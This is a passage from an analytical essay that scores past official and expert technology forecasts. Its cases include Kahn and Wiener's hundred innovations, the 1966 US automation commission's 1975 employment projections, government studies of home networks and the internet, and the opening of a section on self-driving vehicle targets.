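Unlike Fye and colleagues, Mullins found no real difference between time horizons. Forecasts for exactly ten years ahead succeeded 34% of the time, those for 11 to 20 years 33%, and longer ones 36%. The scoring rule probably helps explain this, because it gives a ten-year forecast a window of six years and a thirty-year forecast a window of eighteen, so distant forecasts can be off by more years and still count as successes. Mullins also looked only at long-term forecasts, whereas the earlier work found a gap between long-term and shorter forecasts.

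Kott and Perconti (2018) were considerably more positive in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*. They asked experts to grade the accuracy of forecasts that various authors had made in the 1990s about military technology in 2020. The mean grade was 0.76, which doesn't imply that 76% of the forecasts came true. Technologies for gathering and processing information scored significantly higher than those meant to have physical effects, such as guns.

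They also report that 89% of the forecasts named lines of research that had either materialised or "remain promising". This is a lenient standard, because a weapon can be counted as promising indefinitely, even if engineers have failed to build it for twenty years.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's book *The Year 2000* (1967) is a famous unofficial forecast that makes a useful comparison. It grew out of work for the privately funded commission on the future for which Iklé also wrote, and it lists one hundred technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener thought "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright had a panel of technologists and futurists grade these predictions in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002).

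*Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how eight judges independently graded the forecasts on a five-point scale, from 1 ("Bingo") through 3 ("Not Yet") to 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"). About 45% of the forecasts had an average grade of 2 or better, which counted as accurate. Cheap worldwide communication and "pervasive business use of computers" were among the best, and human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst.

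About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with half or fewer in every other field. Albright attributes the difference to trends already visible in 1967, when computing and communications equipment was steadily getting better and cheaper. Someone who extended those trends would have reached many of the same forecasts.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of the hundred estimates. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected nearly all of the innovations to arrive, which would make them hugely overconfident. If they gave each one a 90% chance and 45 came true, their Brier score is 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving each a 50% chance. Muehlhauser says "a great likelihood" could also have meant something like 65% to 90%, in which case they would still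 have been overconfident, but less so.

### Why nobody should average the percentages

It is tempting to put these results side by side and conclude that experts get about half their forecasts right.

| Review | Forecasts judged | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brandes | Three British panels | Came true by the expected date | A fraction |
| Yokoo | Japanese topics, 1971–1992 | Came true at least partly, at any time before the review | About 70% |
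| Mullins | 435 long-term forecasts | Came true within 30% of the forecast period | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 1990s military forecasts | Graded for accuracy by experts | 0.76 on average |
| Albright | Kahn and Wiener's hundred | Average grade of 2 or better on a five-point scale | About 45% |

Averaging these results would be meaningless because the reviewers measured different things. Albright's scale would count a technology that hasn't arrived, but still might, against Kahn and Wiener, while Kott and Perconti's 89% figure would count it in the military forecasters' favour. How the reviewers treated dates matters even more. Delphi respondents scored about 70% in Japan, where the judges ignored dates, and about 16% in Mullins's sample, where dates decided the result. The two groups answered different questions, so the treatment of dates can't explain the whole gap. But the gap is what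 one would expect if experts are better at predicting whether something will happen than when, as Fye and colleagues found.

Another problem is that Mullins's team left out 43% of the forecasts that were specific enough to check, because they ran out of time or couldn't find good enough evidence. The success rate would be 20% if all of those had failed and 63% if all had succeeded. Neither extreme is likely, but forecasts with good evidence may well differ from those without it. Population forecasts, for example, tend to have good evidence because statisticians routinely count people.

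Most of the reviews also lack a serious baseline. Mullins found that every method did better than an uninformed guess, but this is a weak test because ministers would not have relied on such a guess anyway. Muehlhauser points out that nobody polled other experts in 1967 about Kahn and Wiener's list, so we can't tell which of their correct forecasts were already obvious.

### Where the reviews agree

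The most consistent result is that forecasts about computing, communications or information did better than others. This was true in Japan (when only full successes count), in the sample that Fye and colleagues studied, among the military forecasts and in Kahn and Wiener's list. These reviews cover different countries and decades and use different rules, so the pattern is unlikely to come from any one rule. However, a field with a high success rate can still produce the biggest surprises if forecasters made no forecasts about them.

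There is weaker agreement that the consequences of technology are harder to predict than the technology itself. Wise found this for predictions made before 1940, and forecasts about the economy were the least accurate in Mullins's sample. Neither study tested the kind of claim about jobs that governments most often ask commissions to make.

Not all the reviews found that experts were too optimistic. Brandes checked three of the British panels and found that they were. But Fye and colleagues and Mullins both found that forecasters were about as likely to expect an event too late as too early. Yokoo reports that when judges checked the Japanese forecasts after twenty years, 20% to 30% of the topics that respondents had expected to take longer had already come true, at least partly. Adding ten years to every official date would make some forecasts worse, especially in the life sciences.

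## Were the commissions on automation right about jobs?

Official panels have repeatedly predicted that automation would not cause mass unemployment, and they were right for the periods they considered. But anyone who assumed that the next ten years would resemble the last ten would have predicted the same, so these predictions don't show whether the panels knew anything more. The best test is the 1966 report of the American National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, which included projections of 1975 employment by industry and occupation.

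The sociologist Daniel Bell, a member of the commission, said of automation's effects in the Detroit Free Press, "Nobody knows a damn thing about it". The commission was then starting work with a budget of $800,000. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, a group of 35 intellectuals, activists and technologists, was more certain. In a 1964 open letter to President Johnson, it blamed unemployment on computer-controlled machines. According to a later essay in The American Interest, the committee pointed out that productivity had grown by more than 3.5% for three years running, and expected it to grow even faster.

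### Demand or machines?

The commission explained unemployment with some simple arithmetic. When each worker produces more per hour, a country needs fewer workers to make the same amount, and meanwhile new people keep looking for jobs. To stop unemployment rising, output therefore has to grow at roughly this rate:

required growth = productivity growth + labour force growth − yearly fall in working hours

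Between 1953 and 1960 American output grew by 2.4% a year, and unemployment rose. The commission calculated that unemployment would not have risen if output had grown 0.4 percentage points a year faster. It wrote that "technology eliminates jobs, not work", and concluded that the government had allowed total demand to grow too slowly and that technology mainly affected which workers lost their jobs.

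The commission found that unemployment fell most among the least educated workers in the boom of 1965. The rate fell from 7.6% to 5.9% among workers with eight years of schooling or less, from 4.8% to 4.1% among those who had only finished high school, and from 1.5% to 1.4% among college graduates. The commission pictured the labour market as a queue in which employers take the most attractive applicants first and reach further back as demand rises. If machines had made some workers unemployable, as the rival view held, the boom should have helped the least educated least. Commentary's *Automation and the State* argued for that view, claiming that even the $30 billion of extra demand expected from a recent tax cut could do little for miners and packinghouse workers whose skills nobody wanted any more.

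This is decent evidence, though it covers only one good year, and an average can't show whether any particular miner found work. The commission acknowledged that some people had suffered badly. The number of farmers and farm workers had fallen from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964, and many of those who left had "exchanged rural poverty for an urban ghetto".

Unemployment was 5.1% when Congress passed the law creating the commission and 4.0% when the members finished their report. (The chairman, Howard Bowen, recalled 5.4%, which was the rate in early 1964.) It later dropped to 3.4%, which The American Interest credits to the Vietnam War. War spending adds to demand, so the further fall fits the commission's diagnosis. But most of the decline had happened before the members signed the report, so the diagnosis is less impressive as a forecast.

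Bowen's introduction is not part of the official report, according to a footnote. He wrote that productivity growth "may even accelerate in the decade ahead" and that machines would take over routine and mechanical work. The commission itself did not expect productivity in the whole economy to grow substantially faster over the next decade than the postwar rate of 2.8% a year, and thought a moderate acceleration possible only in the longer run.

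### How quickly new technology spreads

The commission also had to judge whether a new invention might invalidate its forecasts before 1976. Frank Lynn studied 20 major innovations for the commission and measured how long each had taken to reach the market.

| Period | Discovery to recognised commercial potential | Development into a product | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1885–1919 | 30 years | 7 years | 37 years |
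| 1920–44 | 16 years | 8 years | 24 years |
| 1945–64 | 9 years | 5 years | 14 years |

Consumer products took 20 years on average, and industrial products took 34. Edwin Mansfield studied 12 innovations in four industries and also found an average gap of about 14 years between invention and first use. It then took one to 15 years for half the firms in an industry to follow. Mansfield found only a slight and unclear tendency for innovations to spread faster than they used to.

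The commission inferred from this that most technologies with a significant economic effect in the next decade must already be in visible commercial development. That seems to have been right. The microprocessor, which went on sale in 1971, had had little effect on employment by 1976. But the evidence was thin. It covered twenty innovations, about seven in each of three periods, and all of them had succeeded. The commission itself warned that so few cases could not be conclusive.

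It also had a survey of the 36 largest industries, which, according to The American Interest, found that 16 were unlikely to see any automation within ten years. Scoring that claim would require defining automation for each industry.

### The occupational projections for 1975

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics calculated the employment figures on the basis of 3% unemployment in 1975. It worked from the commission's assumption that neither the public nor officials would let demand grow slowly again, but the bureau deserves most of the credit or blame for the details.

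The actual figures below come from Green (1976), in *Employment and Earnings*, the bureau's monthly bulletin. The error is (projected − actual) ÷ actual. For operatives (machine operators, assemblers and drivers), it is (14.8 − 12.86) ÷ 12.86, or 15%.

| Occupation group (millions) | 1964 | Projected for 1975 | Actual 1975 | Difference | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and technical | 8.6 | 13.2 | 12.75 | +0.45 | +4% |
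| Managers | 7.5 | 9.2 | 8.89 | +0.31 | +3% |
| Clerical | 10.7 | 14.6 | 15.13 | −0.53 | −3% |
| Sales | 4.5 | 5.8 | 5.46 | +0.34 | +6% |
| Craft workers and foremen | 9.0 | 11.4 | 10.97 | +0.43 | +4% |
| Operatives | 12.9 | 14.8 | 12.86 | +1.94 | +15% |
| Labourers outside farming | 3.6 | 3.7 | 4.13 | −0.43 | −10% |
| Service workers | 9.3 | 12.5 | 11.66 | +0.84 | +7% |
| Farm workers | 4.4 | 3.5 | 2.94 | +0.56 | +19% |
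| All workers | 70.4 | 88.7 | 84.78 | +3.92 | +5% |

Most of these errors are small for an eleven-year projection. The worst of the important errors was for operatives, whose number did not increase, although the bureau had expected nearly two million more. Clerical employment grew faster than projected while offices were buying computers.

The table slightly overstates the forecasting errors, because the 1964 figures include workers aged 14 and 15 and the 1975 figures don't, and because the bureau changed its occupational categories in 1971. *The quality of BLS projections* (Rosenthal 1999) puts the error at 3.2% for total employment and almost zero for professional and technical workers. Rosenthal was a senior official at the bureau, so this is the agency's assessment of its own work, but the figures agree closely with Green's.

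Measuring the error against total employment makes the projection look more accurate than it was, though, because most of the jobs of 1975 already existed in 1964. If the projected total was 3.2% too high, employment grew by about 15.5 million rather than the 18.3 million the bureau expected, so the bureau overestimated the growth by nearly a fifth.

The main reason was a recession that raised unemployment to 8.9% in the second quarter of 1975, almost three times the assumed rate. The study behind the commission's figures had allowed for this by defining "1975" as some year in the mid-1970s when its stated assumptions held. No such year came, since, as The American Interest notes, unemployment did not come close to 3.4% again for about half a century. A scorer could void the projections on those grounds, but the commission plainly expected governments to keep demand growing and should be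 held responsible for that expectation.

A second error, underestimating the size of the labour force, partly hid the first. Employment of 88.7 million with 3% unemployment implies a labour force of about 91.4 million (88.7 ÷ 0.97), but the actual figure in December 1975 was 93.3 million. Fullerton (1982), in *How accurate were projections of the 1980 labor force?*, reported that earlier reviewers had found the bureau's projections for 1970 and 1975 too low overall, with too many men and too few women. All four of the bureau's projections for 1980 were also too low, mostly because it underestimated how many women would take paid work.

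The commission also warned that if nonwhite workers kept the same share of each occupation as in 1964, their unemployment rate in 1975 would be more than five times the national rate. If their access to better jobs improved only at the recent pace, it would be about two and a half times. In December 1975 the nonwhite rate was 13.7% and the national rate was 8.3%, a ratio of about 1.7. The relative gap was much smaller than either calculation implied. However, five times the assumed national rate of 3% would have been 15%, so nonwhite unemployment was nearly as high as in the commission's worse case.

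Later projections by the bureau were no better. For detailed occupations, Rosenthal found an average error of 20.8% in the projections made for the commission and 24.0% in those for 1995, despite better data and models. In the commission's set, the bureau got the direction of change right for 84% of the occupations Rosenthal could check. In eleven of the twelve misses, the bureau expected growth and the occupation shrank, which suggests some reluctance to forecast decline. The bureau also sometimes overestimated the effect of automation. Carey and Kasunic (1982) found that by 1980 there were many more jobs for cashiers and bank tellers than the bureau had projected, despite talk of a coming "cashless society".

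### Comparing the projections with a trend

A good projection should be more accurate than a simple trend, so the table below compares the commission's industry figures with a trend that assumes each industry's employment kept growing or shrinking at its 1954–64 rate. For services, the trend gives 8.66 × (8.66 ÷ 5.97)^1.1 = 13.04 million. The outcomes and the data for the trend come from the George W. Bush administration's *Economic Report of the President* (2002). These figures count jobs on employers' payrolls, whereas the occupational table counts people.

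| Industry (millions of jobs) | Projected for 1975 | Actual 1975 | Error | Trend | Trend's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | 0.62 | 0.75 | −18% | 0.50 | −34% |
| Construction | 4.19 | 3.53 | +19% | 3.68 | +4% |
| Manufacturing | 19.74 | 18.32 | +8% | 18.40 | 0% |
| Transport and utilities | 4.43 | 4.54 | −3% | 3.81 | −16% |
| Trade | 16.15 | 17.06 | −5% | 14.70 | −14% |
| Finance and property | 3.73 | 4.17 | −11% | 3.96 | −5% |
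| Services | 12.28 | 13.89 | −12% | 13.04 | −6% |
| Government | 14.75 | 14.69 | 0% | 14.13 | −4% |
| Total | 75.88 | 76.95 | −1% | 72.21 | −6% |

The bureau's projections were closer in four industries, and the trend was closer in the other four. The absolute errors totaled 5.4 million jobs for the projections and 5.2 million for the trend, which is effectively a tie. But if the trend starts in 1957 instead of 1954, when the economy was weaker, its errors rise to 7.2 million and the projections are clearly more accurate.

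The recession also explains some of the bureau's worst errors. Manufacturing employed 20.2 million people in 1973, more than the bureau had projected for 1975, and then lost 1.8 million jobs in two years. The bureau's underestimates for finance and services are harder to excuse, because those industries kept hiring through the recession.

Extending the past trend in a straight line would have predicted the broad shift from factory to office work slightly better than the bureau did. The commission reported that white-collar workers had risen from 35% of the workforce in 1947 to 44% in 1964. Continuing that trend gives about 50% in 1975. The bureau projected 48.3%, and the actual share was 49.8%. For professional and technical workers, the bureau came closer than the trend, projecting 14.9% against an actual 15.0%. Overall, the bureau showed some skill, mostly in projecting the total number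 of jobs, where it could count the young people who would soon be looking for work.

### Productivity and inflation

After 1973, US productivity growth fell to about half its postwar rate and stayed low for some twenty years. The commission did not foresee this, and discussed only the possibilities that growth would continue at the same rate or increase. Its forecast that growth would not rise substantially above 2.8% was technically correct, and was much closer than that of the Triple Revolution group, which expected an acceleration.

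The slowdown in productivity growth should have made full employment easier to achieve. When productivity was growing by 2.8% a year, the labour force was growing by 1.9% and hours were falling by 0.3% to 0.4%, output had to grow by more than 4% a year to keep unemployment from rising. With productivity growing half as fast, about 3% would have been enough. Unemployment more than doubled in the 1970s anyway, so runaway automation is a poor explanation for that rise, which supports the commission's central argument.

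The commission's confidence in economic policy has held up much less well. The members wrote that any later rise in unemployment would be "the fault of public policy", not of technology. They assigned the blame in advance, which makes the claim almost impossible to refute. They also overlooked the possibility that a government might know how to raise demand but be afraid to do so because prices were already rising fast. American governments were in roughly that position by the mid-1970s.

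In December 1966, within a year of the report, a reviewer in The New York Review of Books pointed out that the commission had not asked how a government could stop wage and price rises from cancelling out the effect of its deficits, or how it could fight inflation without creating unemployment. The reviewer thought the commission's "relentless determination" to agree had kept awkward subjects out of the text.

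The members' comments support this. The union leaders Joseph Beirne, Albert Hayes and Walter Reuther, along with two other members, complained that the report lacked urgency, while Philip Sporn and Patrick Haggerty thought it gave technology too little praise. Neither group challenged the forecasts in these comments. Thomas Watson refused to be associated with any recommendation on computers, presumably including the proposed national computerised system for matching workers to jobs, but his refusal did not extend to the forecasts.

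### What later writers made of it

Later writers mostly agree with the commission about the number of jobs. In a 2014 post, Conversable Economist calls the fears of the early 1960s unfounded in retrospect and suggests that many economists could still accept most of the commission's diagnosis. It adds that economists today would worry at least as much about inequality, and that they disagree about whether technology will continue to eliminate "jobs, not work".

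*Automation Anxiety* (Akst, 2013) calls the report "sensible" but argues that automation did disproportionate harm to less-skilled workers. It cites research showing that the median earnings of American men aged 25 to 64 fell by 28% after inflation between 1969 and 2009, and by 66% for those who had not finished high school. Automation cannot account for the whole fall, because trade and a growing supply of workers contributed to it. The essay in The American Interest similarly argues that automation began to do serious harm to industry after the recession of 1973–74, by which time the public had stopped debating it.

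Almost all of this happened after the ten years the commission's forecasts covered, so it would be unfair to count it against them. The commission had also asked whether technology might leave the unskilled stranded, and had replied that "no confident answer can be given". But Congress had asked about worker displacement, and the members focused on whether people would have jobs and gave much less attention to what those jobs would pay. The 1966 reviewer had objected to this, arguing that the real issue was how national income would be divided between workers and the owners of machines.

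### Other inquiries, same answer

Other official inquiries into automation reached similar conclusions. In January 1962 the President's Advisory Committee on Labor-Management Policy delivered its report, *The Benefits and Problems Incident to Automation and Other Technological Advances*. Kennedy praised its recommendations for recognising both the opportunities of technology and the "human values involved" (*Statement by the President on Receiving Report on Automation*, 1962). However, recommendations can't be scored as forecasts, and the committee was not independent of the later commission, since Reuther and Watson sat on both.

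Cheap microprocessors revived the fear in the late 1970s. In Britain, a Department of Employment study group concluded in 1979 that microelectronics was unlikely to cause mass unemployment. In Australia, a committee of inquiry chaired by Rupert Myers took a similarly calm view in 1980. Severe recessions followed in both countries. British unemployment passed three million in 1982, and the Australian rate reached about 10% in 1983. Few economists blame microchips for the unemployment in either country, so both panels were probably right about the technology, but anyone who took their reports to mean that jobs were safe would have been misled.

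The US National Academies' *Technology and Employment* (1987) concluded that technological change would not significantly raise total unemployment, although some workers would face painful adjustments. American unemployment then fell from about 6% in 1987 to 4% in 2000. The panel also expected that new technology would not by itself raise the general level of skill that jobs required. This riskier claim now looks less accurate, because the wage premium for college graduates grew, which many economists attribute partly to computers.

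### Insight or baseline?

These inquiries gave the same answer, but they weren't independent successes. They used similar economic reasoning, some shared members, and all could cite the same history, in which new machines had destroyed many occupations without leaving an ever-larger share of people out of work. A forecaster who knew only that history might have put the chance of mass technological unemployment within a decade at 5%. A panel that privately believed the same would get the same Brier score, 0.0025 for each decade in which it didn't happen.

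The commission also earned some credit for resisting fashionable alternative forecasts. Earlier in the 1960s, the economist Herbert Simon had predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and the Triple Revolution letter had attracted wide publicity. The commission was a better guide to the next ten years than either.

A panel's correct prediction that a technology will not break with the past is weak evidence that it would recognise a real break. To illustrate this, the reviewer in The New York Review of Books imagined a national commission of horses meeting in 1907. The number of horses in the United States had risen for as long as anyone had counted them, and reached about 20 million in 1910. The commission would have seen a few cars but no tractors. It would probably have projected steady growth in work for horses, perhaps with a rising share in agriculture,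 and calculated how much extra demand was needed to keep every horse employed. Then cars, trucks and tractors took over, and no amount of government spending could have brought the jobs back.

The reviewer did not predict that machines would displace people as they had displaced horses, and pointed out that people can vote. But a commission that assumes the trend will continue will be right in every decade except the one when the trend breaks, and it did not break in the decades these panels forecast.

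## Did official studies foresee the internet?

From 1978 onwards, official studies predicted that ordinary people would use computer networks at home to read the news, send messages and look things up. Most expected these services to come through satellites, special text services for television sets, or a fibre system run by a telephone company, but people got them over the internet, which no single company or government ran. The clearest exception is a 1994 American academy committee, several of whose members had helped to build the internet.

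The studies addressed four questions: whether homes would be connected, what network they would use, what they would use it for, and who would run it. This section scores each question separately. A claim with no date counts as correct if it came true within twenty years, which is roughly how long Japan's reviewers waited before checking their surveys.

### Television screens and satellites

When the French president asked Simon Nora for advice in December 1976, computers mostly belonged to large organisations. In *The Computerization of Society*, the English edition of their 1978 report, Nora and Minc (1980) expected small firms, the professions and even households to use them. People would consult data banks by telephone, read the replies on their television screens, and send messages that competed with the post. Newspapers might eventually arrive on the screen too. Nora and Minc admitted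 that nobody knew how much demand there would be.

Their predictions about the network were much less accurate. They wrote that "satellites will be the dominant means of communication" and expected optical fibre to serve only a few major routes. By 1998, fibre carried most long-distance traffic, and homes went online over telephone lines.

Nora and Minc worried mainly about IBM, which had 60 to 70% of the world computer market and was planning a satellite. They feared that IBM would control the networks and so take part in "the government of the planet". They wanted governments to launch their own satellites and impose common protocols, the rules by which computers exchange messages. IBM never gained that control, and in 1998 it agreed to sell its data network to AT&T. But Nora and Minc were right that the struggle would move from machines to protocols, and that Europeans might come to depend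 on American companies to store and process their data, though they were wrong about which companies.

Nora and Minc's report also helped shape French telecommunications policy. In the early 1980s the state operator began giving telephone subscribers Minitel terminals, small screens with keyboards that worked over the phone line, and by the mid-1990s France had more than six million of them. A scorer should therefore flag the forecast about homes as one that influenced its own outcome.

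The US National Science Foundation, a government agency, commissioned the next study from the Institute for the Future, a private organisation in California, so it is a borderline official study. It covered teletext, which sends pages of text one way to a television set, and videotex, which also lets the user send requests back. The New York Times reported in 1982 that the institute expected 40% of American households to have two-way videotex by the end of the century. In August 2000, 41.5% of households had internet access, according to the US Commerce Department.

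Whether that counts as a success depends on the meaning of "videotex". Library Technology Guides notes that the institute also used the word as a generic name for systems that bring electronic information into the home, which would include the internet. Videotex in the narrow sense failed in America, where the newspaper groups Knight-Ridder and Times Mirror both closed their services in 1986 for lack of customers. The close match was also partly luck, because household internet access was rising quickly, from 26% in December 1998 to about 50% in 2001.

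The institute made bolder forecasts about society. Newspaper coverage quoted in the blog post *Retro* (barnoldlaw, 2011) said the institute expected people to find friends electronically, by interests and skills rather than age and class, and thought that old people who earned money by working online might be welcome again in the family home. Walton (1982) reported that public education and family life "as we know them" might change dramatically within twenty years. Online friendships did become common, but in 2002 most children still went to school and most parents still went to work, much as they had in 1982.

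In October 1988 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications, published *Telecom 2000*, a 672-page report. Sikes (1989), in *The NTIA Telecom 2000 report*, described its main message as limited government involvement and the greatest possible reliance on private companies. This is mostly policy advice, not a forecast, but private companies did go on to run the networks. Two months earlier, Matos (1988), in *NTIA Information Services Report*, had told the same agency that the business market for online information was thriving and the residential market was very small. That was true in 1988, but a forecast that assumed it would stay true would have missed the growth of the residential market in the 1990s.

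### Managed or open?

By 1994 governments had two designs to choose from. In a managed network, an operator decides which services to carry, guarantees their quality and collects the money. Minitel was roughly a network of this kind. Its operator charged users through their phone bills and split the revenue about equally with the companies that provided the services. In an open network, the operators only move packets, which are small blocks of data, between computers. They handle every packet the same way, whatever it contains, and anyone connected can offer a service.

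Théry (1994), in *Les autoroutes de l'information*, chose the managed design and proposed running optical fibre to nearly every building, so that all French citizens would have the "information highways" at home and at work by 2015. The exchanges would use ATM, a switching technique that gives each service a steady connection at the speed it needs. He calculated that a household watching two televisions, consulting a multimedia service and making a video call at the same time would need 10 to 20 megabits per second. The network would cost 150 to 200 billion francs over twenty years.

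Théry summed up the uses in five points:

- more flexible telephone services
- remote access to company networks
- a Minitel with pictures
- good video calls
- films chosen from a catalogue

Email isn't on the list. But he thought interactive services would matter more than television programmes, and he expected video to become a means of expression for everybody. He wrote that video in 1994 was like a language that everyone understood and hardly anyone could speak, a situation that YouTube changed eleven years later.

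By 2015 about 83% of French households had internet access, but only about 1.4 million subscriptions used fibre all the way to the home. Most of the others used ADSL, which sends millions of bits per second over ordinary copper telephone wires. Théry had insisted that the highways would require replacing nearly all the copper. He also wanted high speeds in both directions, but ADSL downloads much faster than it uploads. Nora and Minc had seen in 1978 that unequal speeds would be enough for consulting data banks, because users send short requests and get long replies. France has since built fibre to most homes, as Théry predicted, but later than he expected.

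He also expected employment in telecommunications and related services to double to 600,000 by 2005 if France built the highways quickly. France didn't build them quickly, so that forecast can't be judged right or wrong.

Later readers remember Théry mainly for his doubts about the internet. He wrote that it had no security system and no directory, that messages could get lost or stuck for hours, and that it could bill customers only by subscription. It couldn't carry voice or pictures well in real time, and its services earned a twelfth of what Minitel's did. He concluded that it could not by itself become the worldwide highway in the long term. But he also called it a precursor, thought an improved version might become America's preferred vehicle for the highways, and took its more than twenty million users as proof of fast-growing demand.

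In Europe, the Bangemann group took a middle position. CORDIS's *Bangemann report Europe and the global information society* lists twenty members, including the heads of Siemens and Philips. The High-Level Group on the Information Society's *Europe and the Global Information Society* calls for competing private companies to build the networks, starting with ISDN telephone lines and moving on to ATM. The group thought the internet was too big and growing too fast to ignore, criticised its security, and advised Europe to follow it closely and play a more active part. Most of the report's statements about uses are targets, such as ten million teleworking jobs by 2000, rather than forecasts.

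The American committee's report for the National Research Council, *Realizing the Information Future* (1994), proposed an "Open Data Network" that would be open to all users, service providers and network providers, and to technical change. In a passage quoted in Elon University's collection of old predictions about the internet, the committee wanted the network to carry services "of all kinds, from suppliers of all kinds, to customers of all kinds". The committee also wanted people to have access as they moved from place to place, whereas Théry defined his highways as fixed infrastructure.

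Much of this was advocacy. The committee wrote that the network would "surely grow" to be capable of connecting every school, library, business and individual in the country. But its members also thought the country had to shape the network's design if it was to meet longer-term social needs as well as short-term commercial ones. They deserve more credit for choosing the right design than for forecasting that it would succeed.

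The National Research Council's *The Unpredictable Certainty* followed two years later, in 1996, and drew on a workshop and a forum held in early 1995. This second committee looked only as far as 2000. It described a trend towards separating the wires from the services that run over them, and stressed how little anyone knew about what users wanted.

### The scores

Another scorer might put several of these verdicts one step higher or lower. "Not scored" means the study contained mainly advice or targets on the point, or no claim definite enough to check.

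| Study | Homes connected | Network | Uses | Who would run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora and Minc, 1978 | Right, but self-altering | Wrong (satellites) | Mostly right | Partly right (state operators, but not IBM) |
| Institute for the Future, 1982 | Right on a broad definition | Wrong (videotex) | Partly right | Not scored |
| NTIA, 1988 | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored | Right (private companies) |
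| Théry, 1994 | Mostly right | Wrong by 2015 (fibre and ATM) | Mostly right | Partly right (France Télécom led, with strong rivals) |
| Bangemann group, 1994 | Not scored | Partly right | Not scored | Right (competing companies) |
| National Research Council, 1994 | Mostly right | Right (open network) | Not scored | Right (many providers) |
| National Research Council, 1996 | Not scored | Right (wires separate from services) | Not scored | Right (many providers) |

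In three of the seven studies, officials got the service right but the architecture wrong. In the two academy reports, the committees got the architecture right but were vague about services.

Only some officials expected interactive television. Nora and Minc and the Institute for the Future expected people to use the television set, and American telephone companies were planning networks for films on demand in 1994. But Théry wrote that viewers would keep watching television passively for a long time, and he put films last on his list. Films on demand eventually became one of the biggest uses of home connections, over the open internet.

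The scores for uses also overstate the studies' foresight, because "consulting data banks" covers almost anything people do online. The studies do worse when judged against what people used in the 2000s. Neither the first three pre-1994 studies nor Théry described a search engine that indexes everybody's pages, an encyclopedia written by volunteers, or an auction site where strangers sell each other old furniture.

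### Why the open network was hard to foresee

Minitel's users surprised its operator by making chat services, many of them erotic, some of the most profitable on the system. But a company could only offer a service that suited the screen and speed of the operator's terminals, and to charge for it, the company needed a place on the operator's billing system.

On the internet, somebody could write a program, put it on a connected computer and let other people use it. Tim Berners-Lee built the World Wide Web this way around 1990 at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, without asking a telephone company for permission. The founders of eBay, Google and Wikipedia didn't ask one either. Their services therefore weren't in any operator's plans, and in 1994 none of the three existed even as a proposal for a panel to examine.

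A panel studying how people will use a network naturally asks the industries that might sell something over it. Théry's chapter on demand covers the press, publishing, broadcasting, video games, banks, shops, schools, medicine, libraries and museums. All of these already existed, and he asked what each would do with faster connections. This is a way to find better versions of old services, and he found quite a lot of them.

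Openness also made the internet's faults easier to repair. Most of Théry's complaints were fair descriptions of the network in 1994. But within a few years the makers of web browsers had added encryption, which let people pay by card, and search engines had taken the place of the missing directory. Faster lines, better compression and programs that store a few seconds of video in advance dealt with much of the trouble with sound and pictures. Nobody had to redesign the core of the network first. Théry treated the faults as limits of the internet itself, when most were missing programs that any competent outsider could supply. (He has a better case on security, which is still a problem.)

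The American committee of 1994 didn't know what the important applications would be either, so it recommended a network that would work whatever they turned out to be. This is probably the best a panel can do when it can't forecast uses, but it depends on being able to build for unknown uses cheaply. A general-purpose network costs little more than a specialised one, which is not true of, say, a railway.

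### Membership and national industry

Théry and the American committee studied the same network in the same year and disagreed about its future. One explanation is their backgrounds, since both recommended a larger version of something they had built themselves. Théry ran French telecommunications from 1974 to 1981, while it was planning Minitel. The American committee included Leonard Kleinrock, David Clark and Lawrence Landweber, whom Elon University describes as internet pioneers. Its special adviser Robert Kahn co-designed the internet's basic protocols.

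France's industrial interests also favoured a fibre and ATM network over the internet. France had Minitel, the world's fourth-largest telephone operator in France Télécom, and the world's largest maker of telecommunications equipment in Alcatel. Théry also credited France Télécom's laboratory with inventing ATM. A fibre and ATM network would have used all of these strengths, while the internet's suppliers were mostly American. The prime minister's letter commissioning the report had already praised Minitel and France Télécom, and asked what French industry could produce for the information highways. The American committee instead had to consider how to build on a research network that the government already paid for.

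But national industry can't be the whole explanation, because the big American telephone companies were making much the same bet as Théry. He cited Bell Atlantic's plan to connect eight million subscribers for $11 billion and Pacific Bell's plan to connect 5.5 million for $5 billion. Both companies later abandoned most of these plans. A committee of their managers might well have written a report like Théry's. Working for a telephone company didn't determine the outcome either, since the National Research Council's committee included researchers from AT&T Bell Laboratories and Bell Communications Research, the local telephone companies' joint laboratory. Experience with computer networks seems to have mattered more than nationality or employer, although a comparison of two panels can't prove it.

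French opinion also changed quickly, while French industry stayed much the same. Du Castel (1995), in *Autoroutes de l'information et société de communication*, criticised Théry for neglecting multimedia collections and the law on stored material. Two years later, the member of parliament Patrice Martin-Lalande gave the prime minister a report, *L'Internet*, whose title called the internet "a real challenge for France". The report cited an estimate that Europe had lost a million jobs because of its lag in information technology.

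A minister couldn't have chosen between the two 1994 reports by trusting the experts, because each side knew its own network best. The growth figures would have been more useful. The number of computers on the internet had been roughly doubling every year, and if Théry's twenty million users had doubled annually too, there would have been 320 million by 1998. The actual number passed 320 million around the end of 1999, so this rough projection was a year or so early, but it would have led the minister to choose the right network.

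## How accurate were official forecasts of self-driving vehicles?

Officials mostly expected self-driving vehicles too early. Engineers often had working vehicles around the date officials had named, but far fewer people could ride in them than officials had hoped. In a 2016 report, the White House estimated that two to three million American driving jobs were at risk, and most of those jobs still exist.

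Ministries and politicians set most of these dates, usually as targets, and few came from expert commissions in the strict sense. A target is a weaker claim than a forecast, but a government that names a year presumably thinks it achievable. It therefore seems fair to score the dates for accuracy, as long as expert panels aren't blamed for dates they didn't set.

### The American automated highway

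In 1991 the US Congress told the Department of Transportation to develop prototypes of an automated road and of vehicles to run on it. The goal was a working "first fully automated roadway or an automated test track" by 1997. General Motors had exhibited driverless cars as early as 1939, at the New York World's Fair, according to the Transportation Research Board's *National Automated Highway System Research Program* (1998), an academy committee's review of the programme. In the late 1970s the company took federal money to look for a system that the country could introduce before 2000.

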